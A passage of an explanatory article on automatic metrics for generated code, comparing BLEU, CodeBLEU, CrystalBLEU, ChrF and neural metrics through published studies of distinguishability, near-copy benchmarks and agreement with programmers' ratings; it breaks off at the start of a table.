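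NIST lowers the weight of n-grams gradually, whereas CrystalBLEU uses a sharp cut-off. With k = 500, CrystalBLEU ignores the 500 most frequent n-grams and gives all others full weight. The two also use different criteria for which matches are uninformative. In C and Java, the keyword `switch` is always followed by an opening bracket, so NIST gives the 2-gram `switch (` a weight of log₂ 1 = 0, however rare it is. CrystalBLEU gives it full weight unless it is among the k most frequent n-grams.

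CodeBLEU does the opposite of both by raising the weight of keywords, so `div` has a weighted match of 0.81 in CodeBLEU, while none of its six remaining tokens match in CrystalBLEU.

CodeBLEU's extra weight on keywords and CrystalBLEU's removal of common ones are each partly justified. A matching keyword is poor evidence that two programs do the same thing, because most programs contain it, but a differing keyword can be good evidence that they do not. If a candidate copies the addition function but wrongly begins with `void`, its weighted match in CodeBLEU falls to 0.84. A CrystalBLEU list for C would almost certainly include `void`. Adding it to the other 14 entries means that the wrong keyword is no longer counted as a single token, and CrystalBLEU is then 0.94, slightly higher than the candidate's BLEU of 0.93.

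## What distinguishability measures and where it misleads

Eghbali and Pradel tested CrystalBLEU's filter with a measure of their own, distinguishability. It is a metric's mean score for pairs of programs that do the same thing, divided by its mean score for pairs that do different things:

$$\text{distinguishability} = \frac{\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E} m(x,y)}{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(x,y)\in U} m(x,y)}$$

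Here m(x, y) is the metric's score for program x with program y as the reference. Researchers sort programs into equivalence classes, so that all programs in a class do the same thing. E contains pairs from the same class, and U contains pairs from different classes. A ratio above 1 means that equivalent pairs score higher on average than non-equivalent pairs.

In the running example, the reference, candidate B (which renames the parameters) and the version that stores the sum in `s` all add two integers, so they form one class, and `div` belongs to another. With equal weights, the two correct candidates have a mean CodeBLEU of 0.76 against the reference and `div` has 0.70, so CodeBLEU's distinguishability, the ratio of the two, is about 1.1. For BLEU and CrystalBLEU, the ratio is undefined on this small sample because both give `div` a score of 0.

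Simantika Bhattacharjee Dristi and Matthew Dwyer quote the original definition of distinguishability in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*. The definition uses all the other members of a program's class as multiple references for that program. Dristi and Dwyer instead compare programs in pairs, which can give a different ratio because extra references raise BLEU.

### How researchers build the classes

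Two programs are strictly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and no general procedure can decide whether they do. Eghbali and Pradel therefore used programs that other people had already tested or labeled. One source is ShareCode, a programming contest website, where solutions to the same problem form a class if they pass all of the site's tests. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset as 6,958 snippets for 278 problems in Java and C++, or about 25 per problem. Two solutions that pass the tests can still differ on inputs that no test covers, but it is reasonable to assume that both solve the problem.

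The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of programs. The ShareCode snippets could form about 24 million pairs, nearly all from different problems. Eghbali and Pradel therefore randomly sampled pairs from each group, and Zhou and colleagues did the same. Because the samples are random, a typical non-equivalent pair contains solutions to two unrelated problems.

The scripts published with *CrystalBLEU* also compute results on BigCloneBench, a large collection of similar Java methods whose labels are much less reliable as evidence of equivalence. According to *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025), BigCloneBench's creators chose 43 common functions, such as copying a file, and searched 2.5 million Java files for methods that might perform them. Human judges decided whether each method performed the function, even if it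 also did other, unrelated things. Any two methods judged to perform the same function became a "true" pair. For copying files, 3,090 methods produced 4,772,505 such pairs, which nobody checked individually.

In BigCloneBench, a method that uploads a file to a server counts as copying a file, and so does one that copies a file as a small step in a longer job. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined a random sample of 406 pairs that are labelled as true clones although the two methods have less than half of their text in common. In 93% of them, the two methods did not have similar functionality. Pairs with this little text in common make up 95% of the true clones in the dataset. It remains suitable for its original purpose, testing tools that search for copied text.

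Such errors can lower distinguishability a lot. Suppose a metric averages 0.4 on equivalent pairs and 0.1 on unrelated ones, for a ratio of 4. If 93% of the pairs labeled equivalent are unrelated, their mean score is 0.07 × 0.4 + 0.93 × 0.1 ≈ 0.12, and the ratio is only 1.2. The real effect is probably smaller, because the mislabeled methods often share some code, but ShareCode is still the better test of the two.

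### The published results

The 1.9- to 4.5-fold advantage reported in *CrystalBLEU* is in distinguishability. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the ShareCode data and added their own metric, CodeBERTScore. It uses a language model to represent each token as a vector that depends on the surrounding code, then matches each token with the most similar one in the other program. Two different names can therefore count as a partial match.

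| Metric | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 5.96 | 6.94 |
| CodeBERTScore | 9.56 | 9.13 |

CrystalBLEU's ratio is 2.5 to 2.8 times BLEU's and 4.1 to 4.9 times CodeBLEU's, which roughly agrees with the original claim. CodeBLEU has the lowest ratio, probably because its structural components give unrelated programs a lot of credit, as they do for `div`.

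### How rescaling changes the ratio

Suppose a metric gives every equivalent pair 0.4 and every unrelated pair 0.2. Its distinguishability is 2. Squaring all the scores turns them into 0.16 and 0.04, and the ratio becomes 4. Adding 0.5 to the original scores turns them into 0.9 and 0.7, and the ratio becomes 1.29. All three versions put the pairs in the same order and separate the two groups perfectly, so none of them is a better metric than the others. (Multiplying all scores by the same number has no effect, so it doesn't matter whether a metric runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.)

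Zhou and colleagues argue in an appendix that distinguishability is not a reliable way to compare metrics and cannot replace human ratings or test results, even though their own metric, CodeBERTScore, had the highest ratio. They raised its output to higher and higher powers, which does not change how it ranks programs, and reached a distinguishability of 120,000. They suspect that any comparison based on absolute scores has the same weakness. Naik left distinguishability out of his study for this reason.

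The published figure of 9.56 for CodeBERTScore probably depends on rescaling too. Its raw scores lie in a narrow range, and Zhou and colleagues found that randomly paired Java snippets average 0.78. The maximum score is 1, so with that average the ratio could not exceed 1/0.78, or 1.28. But they also describe an optional rescaling that subtracts this average, b, and stretches the rest of the scale:

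$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}$$

Subtracting a baseline b from every score has been called a cosmetic change because it does not affect the ranking. But it greatly increases distinguishability, because it moves the mean score of unrelated pairs, the denominator of the ratio, close to zero. If equivalent pairs average 0.95 and unrelated ones 0.80, the raw ratio is 1.19. With b = 0.78 the ratio becomes 0.17/0.02 = 8.5, and with b = 0.79 it becomes 0.16/0.01 = 16. Since b is estimated from a random sample, an error of only 0.01 in the estimate can nearly double the result.

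CrystalBLEU benefits from a small denominator as well. On a set of Python programs, Dristi and Dwyer found that it averaged 0.39 for equivalent pairs and 0.05 for unrelated ones, while CodeBLEU averaged 0.49 and 0.17. The differences between these means are similar, 0.34 for CrystalBLEU and 0.32 for CodeBLEU, yet CrystalBLEU's distinguishability was 8.60 and CodeBLEU's was 2.97. CrystalBLEU's ratio was also less stable, with a standard deviation of 1.40 over ten random samples of pairs, compared with 0.21 for CodeBLEU. If unrelated pairs averaged 0.04 instead of 0.05, CrystalBLEU's ratio would rise by a quarter.

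CrystalBLEU still has an advantage, since a score near zero for unrelated programs is easier to interpret than one of 0.17. But the ratio exaggerates this advantage, because the closer the denominator is to zero, the more a tiny change in it alters the ratio.

A ratio of means also doesn't show how the scores are spread. If a metric gave a score of 1 to 10% of equivalent pairs and 1% of unrelated pairs, and 0 to all the others, its distinguishability would be 10, higher than any in the table. But 90% of the equivalent pairs would get the same score as 99% of the unrelated ones. This is a practical concern for CrystalBLEU, which gives many zeros on short programs.

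### Near copies instead of unrelated programs

Dristi and Dwyer suspected that CrystalBLEU's high ratio also depended on the choice of non-equivalent pairs, because solutions to two different problems share little except common syntax, which CrystalBLEU removes. They measured distinguishability again with non-equivalent programs that look alike.

Their programs came from PIE, a dataset that pairs slow Python programs with faster equivalents. They drew 100 equivalent pairs at random. For the standard test, they made 100 non-equivalent pairs by combining the slow solution to one problem with the fast solution to another. For the harder test, they kept the equivalent pairs but replaced the non-equivalent ones with near copies made using MutPy, a tool that makes small changes to Python code, such as deleting an arithmetic operator or making a loop run zero times. They kept a changed program only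 if its output differed from the original's on every one of 1,000 automatically generated inputs. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

The table has the mean scores and the resulting ratios. CodeScore is a neural metric that learns from the results of running code.

| Metric | Equivalent | Unrelated | Ratio | Near copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 2.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
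| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 8.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

When the non-equivalent programs were near copies, every metric's ratio fell below 1, so the broken programs scored higher on average than the correct ones. CrystalBLEU's ratio dropped by 95.3%, from the highest to the lowest. The same reversal occurs in the running example if candidate A, a near copy of the reference that subtracts instead of adding, replaces `div` as the non-equivalent program. The ratio is then about 0.5 for BLEU and CrystalBLEU and 0.8 for CodeBLEU.

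The percentage drops are hard to compare because they depend on the same scales as the ratios. CrystalBLEU had the furthest to fall partly because its starting value was inflated. CodeBERTScore has the smallest drop, 28.0%, but Dristi and Dwyer point out that it gives almost everything a high score, so its ratio always stays near 1. The fall below 1 is more informative, because adding a constant to all of a metric's scores or stretching the scale cannot change which of the two means is higher.

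The test is deliberately hard. The equivalent programs are rewritten for speed, sometimes with a different algorithm, while the near copies differ from the original by one small edit and never give the right output. Few incorrect generated programs are that close to a reference. The metrics can fail badly on such pairs, but the test does not measure how often such pairs occur in a model's output.

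Dristi and Dwyer also measured how strongly the scores depend on appearance when function is constant. For 1,000 pairs of equivalent programs from PIE, they calculated surface similarity as the average of a value based on the number of character edits between the programs and one based on their syntax trees. A metric of function should give all these pairs about the same score, however different the programs look. Instead, the Spearman correlation with surface similarity was 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore. CrystalBLEU's lower correlation is not necessarily an advantage, because the metric often returned 0, even though its list of removed n-grams had only 50 entries, and Dristi and Dwyer expect that the correlation would be higher with fewer zeros.

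### A harder benchmark and a proposed remedy

Dristi and Dwyer built a benchmark called LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie") to make such failures easier to detect. It has 3,117 pairs of Python programs, each an original and a variant. In 2,652 pairs, the variant comes from MutPy and looks almost the same as the original but usually behaves differently. In the other 465, the variant is a faster version that looks different but nearly always behaves the same. GPT-4 wrote most of these faster versions, and the rest come from PIE.

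LoCaL replaces the yes-or-no label of equivalence with a degree of functional similarity. A program called a fuzzer generates 2,000 inputs for a single function, or 1,000 for a complete program, and runs both versions on them. Functional similarity is the share of inputs for which the two versions give identical outputs. GPT-4 drafted rules to keep the inputs valid (for example, an argument that gives the length of a list has to match the list), and the researchers checked the rules by hand. The mutated variants have an average functional similarity of 0.09, and the optimized ones 0.99.

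Dristi and Dwyer then treated each metric's score as a prediction of functional similarity and calculated its mean absolute error. For comparison, they used 854 pairs from CodeScore's test data, with functional similarity measured the same way.

| Metric | CodeScore's test data | LoCaL | LoCaL, optimized only | LoCaL, mutated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
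| CodeBERTScore | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.87 on the optimized programs means that CrystalBLEU gave them an average score of only about 0.1, although they behave almost exactly like the originals. CodeBERTScore's error is much lower, at 0.16, but a metric that always returned 0.9 would do about as well. Mean absolute error depends on the scale of the scores, as distinguishability does, and BLEU was not designed so that a score of 0.5 would mean that half of the outputs match.

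The existing test data contained hardly any difficult cases. Only 6.9% of its pairs looked different but behaved alike, and none looked alike but behaved differently. In a LoCaL sample of the same size, the shares were 25.3% and 29.2%. This comparison favors LoCaL somewhat, because Dristi and Dwyer chose the category boundaries to maximize the metrics' errors inside the categories relative to those outside.

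They propose training metrics on pairs of this kind. They retrained CodeScore on 2,026 pairs, replacing a growing share of the original training pairs with pairs from LoCaL. With none from LoCaL, the error on held-out LoCaL pairs was 0.46. It fell to 0.15 when LoCaL supplied 20% of the training data and to 0.07 when it supplied all of it. On pairs from CodeScore's original test data, the error rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

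These results are promising, but the models may have learned a shortcut. In LoCaL, the programs that look most alike are usually broken, and those that look less alike usually work. A model could therefore do well by giving near copies low scores, without learning anything about what code does. The held-out pairs come from different source programs than the training pairs, but the same tool made the mutations in both. The training set was also small. The retrained models had an error of 0.40 or more on CodeScore's original test data, compared with 0.08 for the full version, so the experiment does not show that an accurate metric would stay accurate after such training. Dristi and Dwyer call the study exploratory.

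The remedy also applies only to metrics that learn from data. BLEU and CrystalBLEU have no trainable parameters, and CodeBLEU has only its four weights.

### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem

Distinguishability, as Eghbali and Pradel measured it, is how well a metric separates pairs of programs that solve the same problem from pairs that solve different ones. This is useful for finding related code in a large collection. In code generation, however, the candidate and the reference are already for the same task. The question is whether the candidate is correct or only nearly correct, and high distinguishability is not evidence that a metric can separate the two. Bauerfeind and colleagues chose CrystalBLEU partly for its distinguishability, but they used it to compare models' attempts to write the same driving scenarios.

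In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference is a Java method that returns the position of an item in a list. One candidate finds the position with a different kind of loop, and the other returns only whether the item is in the list. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both score the second candidate higher, even though it returns the wrong kind of answer, because more of its text matches the reference.

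Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, tested this with a measure that rescaling can't affect. They automatically made two kinds of changes to short Python programs. Some preserve what the program does, such as renaming a variable, adding code that never runs or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and others alter it, such as replacing `+` with `-` or `and` with `or`. They also paired programs with randomly chosen unrelated ones, so not all non-equivalent pairs are near copies.

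Their measure, average precision, depends only on the order in which a metric ranks the pairs. It is calculated by going down the list from the highest score, recording at each equivalent pair the share of pairs so far that are equivalent, and averaging these shares. If the order is equivalent, non-equivalent, equivalent, non-equivalent, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. Squaring the scores or adding 0.5 to them changes neither the order nor the result.

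In the test set, 42% of the pairs are equivalent, so a random order would score about 42 out of 100. BLEU scored 48.46, CrystalBLEU 48.35, CodeBLEU 50.65 and CodeBERTScore 47.45. CrystalBLEU's large advantage over BLEU disappears here, and CodeBLEU, which had the lowest distinguishability on ShareCode, is slightly ahead of the other three.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CSSG*, used real mistakes instead of artificial ones. Their programs come from CodeContests+, a collection of more than 13 million correct and incorrect submissions to programming contests. For each problem, they took two correct solutions and one incorrect one. They compared one of the correct solutions with the other and with the incorrect one, in about 27,000 such sets across C++, Python and Java. They then calculated Cohen's d, a standardized effect size:

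$$\text{Cohen's } d = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean}_{\text{incorrect}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The pooled standard deviation describes how widely scores vary within the two groups. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the difference between the means nor the standard deviation, and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor. The subtraction in CodeBERTScore's rescaling would therefore have no effect. Squaring does have some effect, but the spread of the scores changes along with the means. In this example, each group has two scores:

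| Version | Equivalent | Non-equivalent | Distinguishability | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Plus 0.5 | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Squared | 0.09, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.09 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

Lu and colleagues compared BLEU and CodeBLEU with TSED and their own metric, CSSG. Both TSED and CSSG count the edits needed to turn one structure into another. TSED compares syntax trees, while CSSG compares program dependence graphs, which record which statements use the results of others and which run only under certain conditions. The study did not test CrystalBLEU.

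| Metric | C++ | Python | Java | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.122 | 0.027 | −0.028 | 0.040 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.018 | 0.063 |
| TSED | 0.179 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.123 |
| CSSG | 0.223 | 0.213 | 0.046 | 0.161 |

All four averages are below 0.2, which is a small effect size by the usual rule of thumb. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen correct solution outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one about 51% of the time with BLEU, whose average is 0.040, and about 55% of the time with CSSG. Chance would give 50%. In Java, BLEU gave the incorrect solutions slightly higher scores on average. Comparing dependence graphs helps a little, but even the best of these metrics is close to chance when both programs are serious attempts at the same problem.

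## Do the scores agree with programmers' ratings?

A metric that often fails to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones could still be useful if its scores agreed with programmers' judgments of which code is better. Programmers can give partial credit to code that is nearly right, as a similarity score does. CodeBLEU's own human study found very high correlations between scores and ratings, but calculated them over only three or four systems per task. Later studies collected more ratings and found weaker agreement.

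### Methods translated from Java to C#

In *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, Tran and colleagues used nine open-source projects that developers had ported from Java to C# by hand. They had three systems translate the Java methods again, and one developer graded 375 randomly chosen translations from each system. A translation got 4 points if it did the same thing as the human version, 3 if it was worth fixing, 2 if the developer could not decide, 1 if it was not worth fixing, and 0 if it was useless.

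Spearman's correlation between BLEU and the grades was 0.523, 0.570 and 0.658 for the three systems, with a mean of 0.583. Better translations tended to have higher BLEU scores, but a single method's score was a poor guide to its quality. For example, one translation with a misplaced brace did not compile but had a BLEU score of 0.673.

Tokenization accounts for some of the disagreement. The scoring treated `IsSimilar(` as one token and `IsSimilar (` as two, so a correct translation could lose points over a space. Splitting the code with a lexer would probably have raised the correlation a little. The grades also depend on one person's idea of what is worth fixing, and that person gave 2,250 grades in about 45 hours, or 72 seconds each on average.

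Tran and colleagues also built an artificial system by rearranging phrases in the translations of mppSMT, the best of the three, without changing the BLEU score. The mean grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.62, so two systems with the same BLEU score can differ greatly in quality. But the rearranged code was badly scrambled (one method had its name at the end), and a real translation system would be unlikely to produce it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often BLEU is misleading in practice.

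RUBY, the researchers' alternative metric, had a mean correlation of 0.775 with the grades. It compares dependence graphs when they are available. That comparison alone had correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, but for one system the researchers could build the graphs for only 75 of the 375 translations.

### Python one-liners and Hearthstone cards

The most detailed study of ratings is *Out of the BLEU*, which first appeared in 2022 and was published in a journal in 2023. It tests BLEU, CodeBLEU, RUBY and three metrics from natural language processing: ROUGE-L, METEOR and ChrF. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR pairs up matching tokens and lowers the score if the matches are scattered. ChrF compares characters instead of tokens. The study does not cover CrystalBLEU, which came out later in 2022.

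The CoNaLa comparison tested five systems (a simple baseline, three versions of a model called tranX, and Codex) on 472 short Python tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Grades ran from 0 to 4, where 1 meant that it would be easier to start from scratch, 2 that the snippet needed significant changes, and 3 that it needed a slight change. The scale therefore measures helpfulness more than correctness, which should suit similarity metrics, since a snippet that is almost right can earn 3 out of 4.

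The table has the average scores, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.37 | 30.97 | 17.51 | 8.74 |
| tranX | 28.58 | 33.02 | 28.30 | 26.69 |
| tranX, more training data | 31.48 | 34.07 | 31.14 | 35.22 |
| tranX, more data and reranking | 33.14 | 34.33 | 32.67 | 40.10 |
| Codex | 33.04 | 46.58 | 42.84 | 59.85 |

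(Reranking means that the system generates several answers and reorders them to find the best one.)

The programmers rated Codex almost 20 points above the best version of tranX, yet tranX's BLEU score is a tenth of a point higher. A likely reason is that tranX learned from CoNaLa's training examples to write code that looks like the reference answers. Codex had only three examples in its prompt, so its good answers may more often have looked different from the references.

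CodeBLEU puts Codex clearly first but scores the other systems close together. The programmers found the baseline's answers nearly useless, yet its CodeBLEU is only 3.4 points below that of the best tranX. ChrF follows the ratings most closely. Pearson's correlation with the ratings, calculated from the averages in the table, is 0.995 for ChrF, 0.89 for CodeBLEU and 0.85 for BLEU. With five systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level, so BLEU's correlation is not significant.

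The second test set was the Hearthstone cards, where each answer is a whole Python class. Two systems, NL2Code and GCNN, wrote classes for 66 test cards, and four programmers graded all of these and the reference classes. Two of the four had played the game for years, and the others studied the rules first. Evtikhiev and Sokolov left out Codex because it had evidently memorized the dataset and reproduced reference classes.

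NL2Code's BLEU score of 74.52 was higher than GCNN's 69.20 by a statistically significant margin, but programmers' ratings of the two systems, 68.18 and 65.53, were too close to tell which was better. Their CodeBLEU and ChrF scores didn't differ significantly either. A larger test set might have revealed a real difference, but probably a small one.

### How large a difference has to be

Five systems form only ten pairs, and two form only one, so Evtikhiev and Sokolov added synthetic systems, a method they took from a study of code summaries. They replaced between 1% and 30% of a real system's worst-rated answers with the best-rated answers any system gave to the same tasks. They also did the reverse, which produced systems slightly worse than the original. This gave them 3,321 pairs of systems for CoNaLa and 435 for Hearthstone.

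They then used a paired bootstrap test on each pair of systems, which draws 1,000 random samples of tasks, with replacement, and scores both systems on each sample. If the same system wins in at least 95% of the samples, the difference is significant. The test can be run separately on the metric's scores and on the programmers' ratings, and the results compared.

Many small differences in score were not statistically significant. On CoNaLa, only 192 of the 590 pairs less than 2 BLEU points apart differed significantly, as did 382 of the 856 pairs less than 2 CodeBLEU points apart. On the much smaller Hearthstone test set, even differences of 2 to 4 points were significant for only 86% of pairs with BLEU and 65% with CodeBLEU. Like the t-tests in CodeBLEU's own study, these figures don't depend on the ratings.

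A mismatch occurs when the metric's scores and the programmers' ratings rank two systems in opposite order, or when only one of the two measures shows a significant difference between the systems.

| Metric | Mismatches on CoNaLa | Mismatches on Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 17.95% | 45.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.53% | 62.5% |
| RUBY | 19.21% | 33.6% |
| METEOR | 14.18% | 42.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.69% | 20.9% |
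| ChrF | 8.49% | 28.3% |

Nearly all of CodeBLEU's 62.5% mismatch rate comes from differences that CodeBLEU missed. It found no significant difference in 356 of the 435 pairs, but the programmers did in three quarters of those. When two systems' CodeBLEU scores differed significantly and by at least one point, the programmers always agreed. BLEU's mismatches on Hearthstone include more false alarms. The programmers disagreed with BLEU on 27.3% of the 128 pairs that were 4 or more BLEU points apart.

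The next table shows how often three of the metrics disagreed with the programmers' ratings on CoNaLa, grouped by the difference in score. The first row covers all pairs whose scores did not differ significantly, however large the difference.

| Difference in score | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 85.5% | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Under 2 points | 2.7% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
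| 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 points or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Evtikhiev and Sokolov conclude that claiming with 95% certainty that one system is better requires a difference of at least five points on CoNaLa and two on Hearthstone. These differences are enough for ChrF but not for BLEU. BLEU requires a difference of about ten points on CoNaLa, and no difference in the Hearthstone data was large enough. For CodeBLEU, differences of five to ten points on CoNaLa fall just short of 95% certainty.

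When two systems had similar BLEU scores on CoNaLa (first row), the programmers still usually saw a difference in quality. Similar BLEU scores are therefore poor evidence that two systems are equally good.

The low mismatch rates for differences under 2 points are probably a by-product of the synthetic systems. Such a small difference is most likely to be significant when the two systems share nearly all their answers, as an original and its slightly improved version do. The improved version has better ratings by construction, so a metric can easily agree with them.

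The pairs are also far from independent. All the CoNaLa systems derive from five real ones, and the Hearthstone systems from two. If BLEU gives a misleading comparison of NL2Code and GCNN, it will probably do the same for many of their variants. The thresholds are best treated as rough guides for these two test sets, because different real systems could have moved them by several points.

The study recommends that researchers test whether a difference in score is significant and publish their systems' outputs, which others need to run a paired test. These two recommendations don't depend on the exact thresholds.

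### Why characters may suit code

Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend ChrF over both BLEU and CodeBLEU. ChrF removes the spaces, splits both programs into runs of one to six characters, and computes precision and recall for each length. It averages the six precisions to get P and the six recalls to get R, and combines them as

$$\text{ChrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

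With β = 2, the metric weights recall more heavily than precision, so missing code lowers the score more than extra code does. The metric needs no tokenizer, and writing `a+b` or `a + b` makes no difference to the score.

ChrF gives partial credit for similar names. If the reference has `user_count` and the candidate has `user_counts`, a token-based metric finds no match, but the ChrF for the two names is 0.97. Names in code often consist of meaningful parts, so similar names often refer to related things. ChrF also gives a long name more weight than a bracket. In `sorted(numbers)`, the two names are half of the tokens but 13 of the 15 characters. This reduces the weight of common punctuation, somewhat as CrystalBLEU does, but ChrF doesn't need a list of frequent n-grams.

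ChrF is also less erratic than BLEU on short lines. Compared with `return a + b ;`, the faulty `return a - b ;` has a ChrF of 0.63 and the renamed `return x + y ;` has 0.47, while both have an unsmoothed BLEU of 0. The faulty line still scores higher than the renamed one under ChrF, as it does under smoothed BLEU.

Character matching can also reward text that does nothing. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference deletes a folder with `shutil.rmtree(folder)`. ChrF scores the bare expression `(folder)` above `os.rmdir(f)`, even though only the second calls a function for deleting folders. If `user_counts` is an undefined variable, which it may be, a score of 0.97 is far too high.

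### Ratings of single snippets

Evtikhiev and Sokolov compared metric scores with the CoNaLa ratings only for whole systems, but Zhou and colleagues used the same ratings for single snippets when they tested CodeBERTScore. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same task, so a metric could not agree better with the ratings just by giving higher scores on easy tasks.

| Metric | Kendall | Pairs in the programmers' order |
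|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.350 | 68% |
| BLEU | 0.374 | 69% |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.411 | 71% |
| ChrF | 0.470 | 74% |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.517 | 76% |

The last column is calculated from Kendall's coefficient and leaves out ties. Guessing would get 50%. All five metrics do better, but BLEU still gives the worse answer the higher score in almost a third of the pairs.

CodeBLEU is last, probably because a single line has little structure to compare. CrystalBLEU's advantage over BLEU is small and depends on the coefficient, since its Pearson correlation is slightly lower than BLEU's (0.598 against 0.604). CodeBERTScore's lead may be partly due to tuning, because Zhou and colleagues chose some of its settings on part of the CoNaLa data. Each snippet has only four or five grades, so the ratings are very noisy, which lowers all the correlations. The true agreement is probably somewhat better than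 the table shows.

There is also some evidence that a similarity score can capture part of a program's usefulness that a pass-or-fail result misses. Bauerfeind and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Victor Dibia and colleagues, in which raters judged answers to HumanEval problems for accuracy, value to a programmer and the effort needed to correct them. The study's metrics included edit similarity, which is 1 minus the number of character edits between two programs divided by the length of the longer one. Edit similarity correlated better than BLEU with all three ratings. Pass@k correlated better still, and a combination of pass@k and edit similarity correlated best.

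### Ratings of code from newer models

The CoNaLa and Hearthstone ratings cover systems from 2021 or earlier, and almost all the CoNaLa answers are single lines. Two studies from 2025 used newer models and longer programs.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, collected 150 translations between programming languages and 150 functions written from descriptions, using 12 code models released in 2023 and 2024. Most of the functions were for tasks from real software projects. Two experts graded each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows Kendall's correlation between each measure's scores and the average grade, along with the agreement between the two experts. ChrF++ is a version of ChrF that also counts single tokens and pairs of tokens.

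| Metric | Translation | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| ChrF++ | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| METEOR | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Agreement between the experts | 0.72 | 0.63 |

On generation, BLEU, CrystalBLEU and ChrF++ rank in the same order as on CoNaLa, and all three are about as good as a language model that grades the code without seeing the reference. On translation they are far worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the models tended to copy the original program's structure, while the reference was often a rather different implementation. The generation tasks depended mainly on calling supplied functions with the right arguments, and matching text is a reasonable way to check that.

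The experts could see the reference while grading, which may have made them favor answers that resembled it. The study did not test CodeBLEU.

Bauerfeind and colleagues appear to have tested the newest models of any human study of these metrics, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eleven researchers with automotive experience rated driving scenarios that five models wrote in Scenic. The raters saw each script next to a video of the simulation it produced.

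| Metric | Pearson, five models | Pearson, single scripts |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| ChrF | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Edit similarity | 0.85 | 0.26 |

None of the correlations across models reaches the 0.878 needed for statistical significance with five data points. For single scripts, CrystalBLEU's correlation is so weak that its 95% confidence interval includes zero, possibly because its list of frequent n-grams comes from a narrow corpus.

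The values for single scripts are probably low partly because the researchers rated only scripts that produced a simulation, which narrows the range of quality. Bauerfeind and colleagues advise against using automatic scores on small test sets and consider even their own 30 scenarios too few.

No published human study appears to have tested BLEU, CodeBLEU or CrystalBLEU on code from models released in 2026. One reason may be that researchers have lost interest, as *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as increasingly marginal in research on code generation. Researchers who propose new metrics often reuse programmers' ratings from earlier studies. For example, *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of language-model judges on several datasets, including the CoNaLa and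 Hearthstone ratings.

The missing evidence matters because the metrics are still in use. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), a study of automated code review, scores generated patches with CodeBLEU and cites its wide use in earlier work. It also uses language models to count quality problems in the patches, and it checked those counts against two researchers' annotations, with correlations from 0.395 to 0.684. On CoNaLa, BLEU underrated Codex, the strongest model, more than any other. If this was because Codex wrote good code that differed from the reference solutions, BLEU could underrate current models too, but only new ratings can show whether it does.

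## Do the scores predict whether the code works?

BLEU and CrystalBLEU both score the wrong method higher than the correct one in the Java example from Zhou and colleagues, where the task is to find an item's position in a list. The reference loops through the list with `for (Object elem: this.elements)` and keeps count in a variable `i`. The wrong candidate has the same loop but returns `true` or `false` instead of the position. The correct candidate loops with `for (int i=0; i<this.elements.size(); i++)` and fetches each item with a separate call.

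| Candidate | Correct? | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU | CrystalBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
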